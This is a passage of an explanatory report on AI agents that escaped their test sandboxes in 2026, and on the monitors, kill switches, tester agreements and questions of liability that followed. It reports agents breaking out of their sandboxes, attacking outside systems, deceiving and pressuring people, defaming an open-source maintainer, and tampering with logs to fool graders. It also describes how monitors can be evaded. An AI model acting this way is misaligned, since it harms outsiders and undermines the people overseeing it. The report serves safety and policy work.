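The simplest enforcement tool is a default-closed network, which allows only connections on an approved list and works even if nobody is watching. Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar rule that denies frontier models live internet access during training. OpenAI restricts what a model can do inside its sandbox, separates the job from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers to look for gaps.

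Closed networks tend to fail at the connections they still allow. OpenAI's July test was closed except for an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents got out through it. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had been tightening its networks for two months by then.

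Anthropic no longer relies on a closed network alone. It found that it had been depending largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic now works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

### Blocking an action before it runs

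In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that it had built for its own tests after the incidents. The classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then decides what to do.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests run inside its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it was not supposed to. It did find that models had used configuration errors in some sandboxes, although none of these errors led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic is still fixing them.

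Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps. Much of what Mythos 5 did to publish its package, such as opening an account and uploading code, is routine for legitimate programmers. OpenAI argues that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track what an agent is trying to do over a run of hours or days. In one of its examples, a model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

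Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this problem because it checks for unexpected internet access, among other things. In the Mythos 5 run, that access would have been a reason to stop long before the package existed.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 that it had built a separate system for stopping agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

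Each job first registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engines then refuse all its requests.

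Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store that OpenAI uses to handle the huge number of these checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, so the agents stop rather than run unchecked.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. All of its research passes through a few engines, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, so a badly written experiment cannot skip the check.

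The 35 seconds start when the stop instruction arrives, not when the agent misbehaves, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The system halts the model, but the research program may keep running, and so may anything the agent has already started on other machines. If Anthropic had halted Mythos 5 just after the model published its package, the package would have stayed available until PyPI took it down. When OpenAI responded to the July incident, its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 software repositories that the models had used to exchange messages.

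Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj reports that OpenAI could already take down the models it serves to customers, because it runs them more centrally. That may be a less precise control, since taking down a deployment could affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Deciding to stop

OpenAI has been slowest at deciding whether to stop an agent. On 27 June, a security tool alerted its staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced the scanning to the cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the package service to pass messages, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents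 reached the internet through another flaw.

OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reversed the default in June, when staff had needed a reason to stop the run.

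This arrangement worked only in part during the September incident. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. According to Diario TI, they ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the most serious category, the August rule should have led to a pause within about half an hour.

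Control Room would have helped with the automatic stop but not with the confusion. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that serious alerts should automatically pause a run as well as page someone, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks, but not how OpenAI or its customers use the finished models.

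### Do ordinary safeguards prevent these attacks?

OpenAI's July test ran without several protections that its customers normally get. To measure their effect, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its scope while attempting the same cybersecurity tasks. Preliminary experiments found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. Those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

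This change takes fairly little effort and has a large effect. The harness and the instructions are also separate from the classifiers that testers need to switch off, so a tester could tell a model to stay in scope and still measure how well it hacks. OpenAI changed both the harness and the instructions, so it is harder to tell which one caused the effect. "Can fall" also describes a favourable case. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

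OpenAI also tested a reviewer that it offers to customers. A second model checks any action that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user to approve it. In OpenAI's experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it was tested on. Deployers can switch it on themselves, so it may be the most practical of these tools for ordinary users.

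OpenAI did not run its misbehaviour monitors during the July tests that went wrong. It has since run its current monitors on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). In the actual incident, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, after the break-in was over. The replay somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have worked in July, because OpenAI improved them after studying the incident.

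### The base-rate problem

Monitoring is difficult partly because the runs that go wrong are so rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, which is close to the upper limit that Irregular reports for its advanced simulations. In 100,000 runs, 10 will go wrong and 99,990 will not. Now suppose that a monitor catches 99% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
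- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9, or about 1,000.

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of runs correctly. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than four working weeks to check them all. At Anthropic's July rate of 1 bad run in about 23,500, the same monitor would raise about 4 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

Catching more of the bad runs hardly helps, because even a perfect catch rate would add only a tenth of an alarm in the example. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 good run in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

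A classifier that checks every action needs an even lower false-alarm rate. Some of the runs in the 2026 incidents contained well over 1,000 actions. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of actions and ended the task each time, almost no run of that length would finish. To interrupt only 1% of harmless 1,000-action runs, it could wrongly flag only about 1 action in 100,000, assuming its errors are independent.

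#### Why security tests make it worse

An agent that scans a network and collects passwords is suspicious in most settings, but in a hacking test it is doing what the tester asked. Irregular found that existing monitoring products and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate attacks, so the 1% false-alarm rate in the example is optimistic. If a monitor flagged half of the harmless runs, the tester would have to sort through about 50,000 false alarms to find the same 10 real ones. Reading only the start of each transcript does not help much, because the bad runs tend to go wrong late.

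An attack on an outsider differs from a legitimate test attack mainly in its target, so a monitor needs to know the scope of the exercise. Anthropic asks testers to give their monitor this information. The monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the run goes out of scope. Whether testers are contractually required to do this depends on their agreement with Anthropic.

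A closed network makes the monitor's job much easier. If no part of a test needs the internet, any outside connection is a violation, and nobody has to work out whether it was malicious. AISI's July test was harder to monitor because its agents were allowed to go online, so a connection to GitHub, where the attack took place, could be normal.

#### Checking in stages

OpenAI deals with false alarms by running checks that need little computing power first and more demanding ones later. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they work. The first layer is activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts that many of their alarms will be false. A second AI model then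 reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive jobs a last stage compares the transcript with network logs before anyone is alerted.

In the example above, a second reviewer with the same error rates would look at only the 1,010 flagged runs. It would forward about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones, which a person can check in an afternoon. This works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In a security test, both might flag the same legitimate attack. Network logs help because they are a different kind of evidence, showing where an action went as well as what it looked like.

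OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample would include a particular missed action only 1 time in 20, so it is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss than for preventing harm. Training runs of frontier models, and staff use of its coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

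A tester that wrongly stops a run can usually repeat it, whereas a deployer may lose hours of real work, so automatic stops should be easier to accept in testing. But the runs that a monitor stops are likely to be the ones with the most aggressive attacks, and a tester that left them out of its results could make a model look less capable than it is.

### Models that are harder to monitor

These monitoring systems depend on a model's reasoning and actions revealing what it is doing. OpenAI calls this monitorability, and gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

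Developers can make this worse by accident. If training punishes a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave. Anthropic adjusted the classifier it uses in training to avoid teaching its models this. In spring 2026, it also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had been rewarding or penalising models for their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI recommends that automated graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning. A tester cannot correct any of this, because it happens before the tester receives the model.

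Agents may also interfere with the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. It now recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can edit. When a tester uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can keep a second copy of the transcripts that the agent cannot reach from the tester's sandbox.

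## What should a developer and an outside tester agree before a test?

Most of the faults behind the 2026 incidents, including Irregular's open connection and Anthropic's false prompt, existed before any agent started work. A developer and a tester can find such faults before a test if they have agreed who will look for them.

### Anthropic's conditions for testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By the end of August 2026 it had asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and had resumed the tests. Anthropic said it singled out these testers because they work without the classifiers that protect ordinary customers, and because hacking tests, which are repeated many thousands of times, encourage a model to look for ways around obstacles. The practices do not apply to customers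 whose models have safeguards on. Anthropic was still writing separate practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

The sandbox should be sealed by default, and the tester should check that it is before every evaluation. This condition alone would probably have prevented all of the Irregular incidents, and it takes little effort to meet. To check, someone tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirms that the attempt fails.

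The tester should also have the model test its own sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. This guards against what happened to OpenAI in July, when agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about and that a check of the settings would not have found.

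Anthropic recommends doing this at length, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw in any one run. It would find the flaw in fifty trial runs only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999^50), but would almost certainly find it in an evaluation of 5,000 runs (1 − 0.999^5000 is about 99%). Real trials should do better than this, because a model told to escape will find a flaw more often than one busy with another task, but a handful of trials is still too few.

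Testers should confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because an agent that cannot complete its task tends to look for another way. This check would have missed the problem with the research model's target, which shut down partway through the test. Letting the model give up without penalty would cover that case. A solvable task can also be unsafe, because the intended solution may itself be an attack, as it perhaps was in the PyPI exercise.

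Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants these written as instructions rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false. Someone also has to check the finished prompt against the environment, especially when different companies supply the two, as in Irregular's tests.

Finally, testers should watch each run live, using a monitor configured with the test's scope, and end the run if the agent goes outside that scope. An alert alone may not be enough, as OpenAI's slow response in September showed.

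These conditions apply to the tester, although Anthropic was at fault for the false prompt and the broken stop command in January. Anthropic says it now follows the same practices internally, which deals with part of the problem. A fuller agreement would also list what the developer must give the tester, such as a working stop command and a warning about the model's known failings. Anthropic says its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, had already described both failings it found in the incidents. A tester who read them had some warning, but a general description is less useful than advice about a particular test.

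### What the others have promised

The other three organisations have announced changes too.

| | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default | Only if AISI can justify it, with finer control over what agents can reach | New protocols, with best practices to follow in a white paper | Will review how it assesses requests for access |
| Testing the sandbox | Before every evaluation, with the model trying to escape | Design assumes that the model may exceed its remit | Internal team to challenge assumptions about containment | Will review what isolation it expects |
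| Checking the task | Solvable in principle | Correctly specified and solvable by the intended route | Fictional names checked again before each run | Not mentioned |
| Agreeing the scope | In every prompt, as instructions | Named missing instructions as a contributing factor | Clearer process for documenting each set-up with the customer | Will review how it agrees scope with testers |
| Live monitoring | Ends the run | Flags or blocks out-of-scope actions | Better log monitoring, and more manual review | Will review monitoring and stop conditions |

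AISI's changes are the most similar to Anthropic's. AISI disclosed that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its hacking exercises, where an agent with internet access could do the most damage.

On 4 August, a day after AISI told it about the July incident, OpenAI published a list of subjects to review, not a list of conditions. It said it would bring together national AI institutes, testers and other laboratories in the following weeks.

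Irregular promised the white paper because it thinks the field urgently needs to discuss standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, which is a significant gap because four of the largest developers have used Irregular's tests.

### Guidance issued since the incidents

The nearest thing to a joint standard is the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October. It overlaps with much of Anthropic's list, including written scope, a strict list of permitted network connections, and trying to break the controls before relying on them. It also goes further in places. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance recommends that the organisation's leaders be satisfied with the risk before a run starts. After an incident, the organisation should also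 confirm that its new controls would have caught the agent, for example by replaying what the agent did.

The law firm behind that article expects the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, even though the guidance is expressly not legal advice. It recommends that companies review their contracts with developers, including clauses on notice, cooperation and indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses). The contract would also have to name the "operator", which has most of the work under the guidance, because two companies may share that role.

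Guidance on how to run evaluations covers containment in less detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which explains to outside testers how to choose, run and score a test. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an evaluation guide from the US standards institute, and leaves the problems specific to testing agents, including how to configure the sandbox, to that guide and other documents.

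This guidance also shows why testers may resist a closed network. It advises them to make test conditions as realistic as is practical, and warns that a test can underestimate a model's ability if the tester does not draw it out fully. Irregular makes much the same argument for internet access. A tester that closes the network may have to accept a less realistic result, and should say so in its report.

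### Records, notices and tracing

Under the network's guidance, testers who refine a test should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts require similar records for the test environment, because a contract covers a single engagement while a tester may use the same infrastructure for many customers.

It proposes that the tester give the customer a dated record of every run. The record would list the version of the environment, the network access in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the system. It would also say where to find the evidence the tester kept. A promise that the environment is isolated cannot replace the record, because the record is needed most when the environment turns out not to be isolated.

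The tester would also have to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Most incident clauses apply only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The commentary would limit the duty to serious defects in systems the customer's runs had used. The notice would identify the affected runs, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks and any evidence still missing.

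Lastly, a customer could ask the tester to trace and report which past runs used the faulty configuration. This is difficult without good records. Logs expire, configurations change without anyone noting which runs used them, and the team that ran the test may not maintain the software. The commentary argues that a right to tracing would push testers to keep good records from the start. It would also help smaller customers, who have less influence over a tester than a large laboratory does.

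### What these terms would have changed at Irregular

In January 2026, an agent running Opus 4.6 reached a third party's machine from one of Irregular's environments. A proper run record would have shown open internet access, while Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it had none. Anyone who compared the two would have seen the problem months before Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Such early detection is the largest benefit the terms could have had, but it depends on the tester measuring the network access and somebody reading the result. If Irregular had written "isolated" because that was the design, the record would have repeated the mistake.

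The duty to notify would have saved less time, because Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. But the proposed terms would have required Irregular to notify every customer that had used the environment, including any whose agents had done nothing wrong, and to tell them which runs to check. Irregular has said only that it made sure the affected parties were notified.

A deadline for notices would have helped more in AISI's case. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. OpenAI was not AISI's customer, but an access agreement could also set such a deadline.

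With tracing, Anthropic would probably have found the January incident before September. Given a list of the runs that had used the open connection, it could have read those closely instead of searching all 141,006. Even a list of 5,000 runs would have cut the search by more than 96%.

A record of the scenario behind each run would also show whether Irregular or Anthropic is right about how many scenarios were involved.

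None of these terms would have stopped an agent that had already found a real target. They also protect only the organisations that sign the contract, so they would have given no rights to the companies whose systems the agents entered.

### Testing in two or three days

Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours makes all of this harder. The longest of Anthropic's runs that went wrong lasted 34 hours. If a tester started a run of that length at the beginning of a 48-hour window, it would have 14 hours left to examine what the agent did, and it would have thousands of other runs to consider.

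The tester can do some checks before the test period starts, such as confirming that the network is closed, the task is solvable and the fictional names are still unused. But Anthropic wants the model under test to attack the sandbox, and the tester cannot begin that check until it has the model. Unless the developer allows extra time, the check will take time away from the test itself.

Irregular did not say who sets these deadlines. Since the tests come before a release, the developer's schedule presumably strongly influences them. A developer that adds conditions without adding time is asking its tester to do less testing, less checking or both.

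### How a developer could weaken an independent finding

Anthropic's conditions give it a say in how others test its products. Even without such conditions, a developer that hosts the model can watch a test and stop it. It could use this power to protect outsiders or to avoid an embarrassing result.

The developer might refuse internet access for the test most likely to reveal a danger. It might also learn what is in the test. The network's guidance warns that models trained on the contents of a test may score higher on it than on unseen questions, and suggests keeping test material private. Keeping it private is difficult when every task passes through the developer's servers.

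Stopping a run early can also mean losing evidence. If someone had stopped Mythos 5 at its first step outside scope in July, the GitHub maintainer would not have faced the pressure campaign, but AISI would not have learned that the model would invent reviewers to deceive a volunteer. A tester can reduce this loss by stopping the live run and continuing the episode in a simulated internet, much as Järviniemi and colleagues later did for the GitHub attack. The model may behave differently if it detects the simulation, but no outsider is harmed.

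The public disputes have been about what testers and other evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026, according to two people familiar with the talks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence days later. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

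A company that has the right to veto a tester's report may not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic block or redact their work. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. In this case, the limited access probably restricted what they could find more than the veto did.

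OpenAI's influence was more visible in the Hugging Face investigation. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. Changes of emphasis still matter, because many readers judge an incident by what a report puts first.

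### Why independence matters

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident, argues that the public needs to see the evidence about AI risk as well as the evaluators' verdicts. Cotra notes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If experts cannot yet agree on a method, an evaluator's approval gives little assurance to people who cannot examine the reasons for it.

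This argument is weaker for scores on hacking tests, which are easy to check, than for questions such as whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real people. Anthropic changed its interpretation of evidence on that kind of question between July and September, so an outsider who saw only the July conclusion would have been misled.

Publishing the details of a test helps outsiders find faults in the tester's work too. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI released some of the prompts from its July exercise, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not do the same for their incidents. The released prompts let readers judge how far the instructions had encouraged the agents.

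Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But according to a person Reuters spoke to, information a laboratory considers a trade secret may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

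### Arrangements that try to keep both

Anthropic now offers outside evaluators three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started here.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of the report, and the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
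- At the highest level, they have similar publishing rights and access close to that of an employee. METR has this level, with six staff using Anthropic's office space and internal systems.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and any redactions must be narrow. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content, so readers learn that there is a disagreement. OpenAI's stated practice, which is weaker on this point, is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

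New evaluators have the weakest publication rights and depend most on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. That may prevent careless leaks, but it also means that an evaluator must satisfy the company it is assessing before it can publish freely.

Money can compromise independence as well. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm with which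 it already runs a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would not meet the letter's stricter standard.

Another proposal could make shared faults harder to find. According to Reuters, companies have discussed preventing leaks by barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the same rule applied to outside testers, they could no longer compare several developers' models, as AISI did in July, and no one else can make that comparison.

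### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. For testers, it would prevent a developer from punishing those who worked in good faith and published their findings. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for such protection, as well as full independence and broad access to models, according to RBC-Ukraine.

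Protecting testers from lawsuits would not be enough, because a developer can also withhold the model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release. A useful safe harbour would also have to prevent developers from cutting off testers because of what they find. This would be hard to enforce, since a company can usually give another reason.

The protection should also apply only to claims by the developer. AISI and Irregular were both trying to make models safer when their agents reached people who had not agreed to take part. If the law excused every well-meaning tester, those people would bear the harm from its mistakes. A safe harbour could instead require testers to protect outsiders by meeting containment conditions like Anthropic's.

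The agreement could let the developer keep its power to stop a run, provided that the run record shows who stopped it, when and why, and that the tester may publish that entry. A developer that stopped a run to protect someone outside the test would have no reason to object to these terms.

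## Who is responsible when a customer's agent acts on someone else's platform?

Most agents are working for customers rather than being tested, and the customers often leave them running. If an agent causes trouble on a platform, the deployer, the developer and the platform could each have prevented some of it. The person affected may have no contract with any of them.

### What the developer and the deployer each owe

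On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users act responsibly. The authority issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

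Singapore's governance framework for AI agents is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built them or bought them, so a company cannot excuse its agent's conduct because somebody else trained the model.

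This makes sense for things that only the deployer controls. A developer does not know that a customer has given an agent the password to the company's main database. The deployer does, and it can give the agent an account with fewer permissions instead, or require a person to approve payments.

Developers' terms also put much of the burden on the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Its usage policy, revised in September 2025, forbids them from using its models to break into computer systems without permission. This ban is easy to apply to a customer who orders a break-in, but harder to apply to one who gives an agent a harmless goal and later learns that it broke into a system. The account clause still covers that customer. Both rules are between Anthropic and the customer, so outsiders, such as the platform's owner, generally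 can't enforce them.

The developer is still responsible for what the deployer cannot change, mainly how the model behaves in situations its instructions don't cover. The developer also chooses the default instructions and tools that come with the product. OpenAI's experiments suggest that these defaults can greatly reduce attacks on systems outside an agent's scope. The defaults probably do more good than a written policy, because many deployers will never think to define a scope.

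### Is this like cloud computing?

Cloud providers and the companies that rent their computers already divide such work under an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures what it puts on the machines, including its data, its passwords and the settings that control who can get in, so it is responsible if it leaves a database open to the public.

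This model fits much of an agent's surroundings. Credentials, network access and spending limits are all settings, and a deployer that grants too much access makes the same kind of mistake as the customer with the open database.

The comparison with a rented server fails for the agent's decisions. A rented server runs the program the customer installed, so an investigator can usually trace a fault to either the customer or the provider, but an agent chooses steps that neither of them wrote down. In the Irregular incidents, Opus 4.7's attack looks partly like a customer's configuration error, since a clear ban would probably have prevented it. Mythos 5's persistence looks more like a defect in the provider's product.

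A deployer also cannot check its share of the controls as reliably as a cloud customer can. A firewall rule has the same effect every time, but an instruction to an agent may stop working after a few turns, or work differently after the developer updates the model.

Finally, the cloud arrangement barely covers harm to outsiders. When someone uses a rented server to attack another computer, the victim can usually look up which provider owns the server's address and complain to that provider. The victim of an agent may not know whom to contact.

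### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending them many poor submissions, so they required a person who understood the change to be involved in any new code.

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it under this rule. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched the maintainer's work and personal information and published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

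Shambaugh had reserved the task for new programmers, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken. Shambaugh explained in a second post that the maintainers had later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

Nobody outside the project knows for certain whether a person told the agent to retaliate. The agent used OpenClaw, a free tool that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file that both the owner and the agent can edit. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but its owner could still have given it a standing instruction to fight back.

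The post did some damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

#### Finding the owner

Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer it was running on. No company could shut down every OpenClaw agent, because the tool runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and uses a mixture of commercial and open models. Shambaugh could only appeal publicly for the owner to get in touch.

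The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The owner apologised and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication.

The owner ran the agent in a virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the owner's personal data but not other people, because the agent could still publish anything about them. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to Shambaugh's later account, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the owner left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why.

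The deployer had by far the most control and deserves most of the blame, even if the owner's account is true. The model providers could have trained their models to refuse to write such a post, but each saw only part of the agent's activity. GitHub was better placed to limit the damage because it hosted both the agent's account and its blog.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, the agent is clearly Perplexity's product. Customers want it to act for them, but Amazon objects to the agent acting on its platform.

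Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how it works when a user asks it to find something on Amazon:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers work out the next step and send back instructions.
3. The browser, on the user's own computer, sends the request to Amazon.

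Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in its user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to websites. The label would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

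#### The rulings so far

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon and barred Perplexity's shopping agent from the platform. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, a user's permission is not enough if the platform has refused the agent access. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold about a week later.

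On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges took this to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

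The court kept its ruling narrow, stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point out that a court might rule differently on a product whose servers contact the website directly.

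Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

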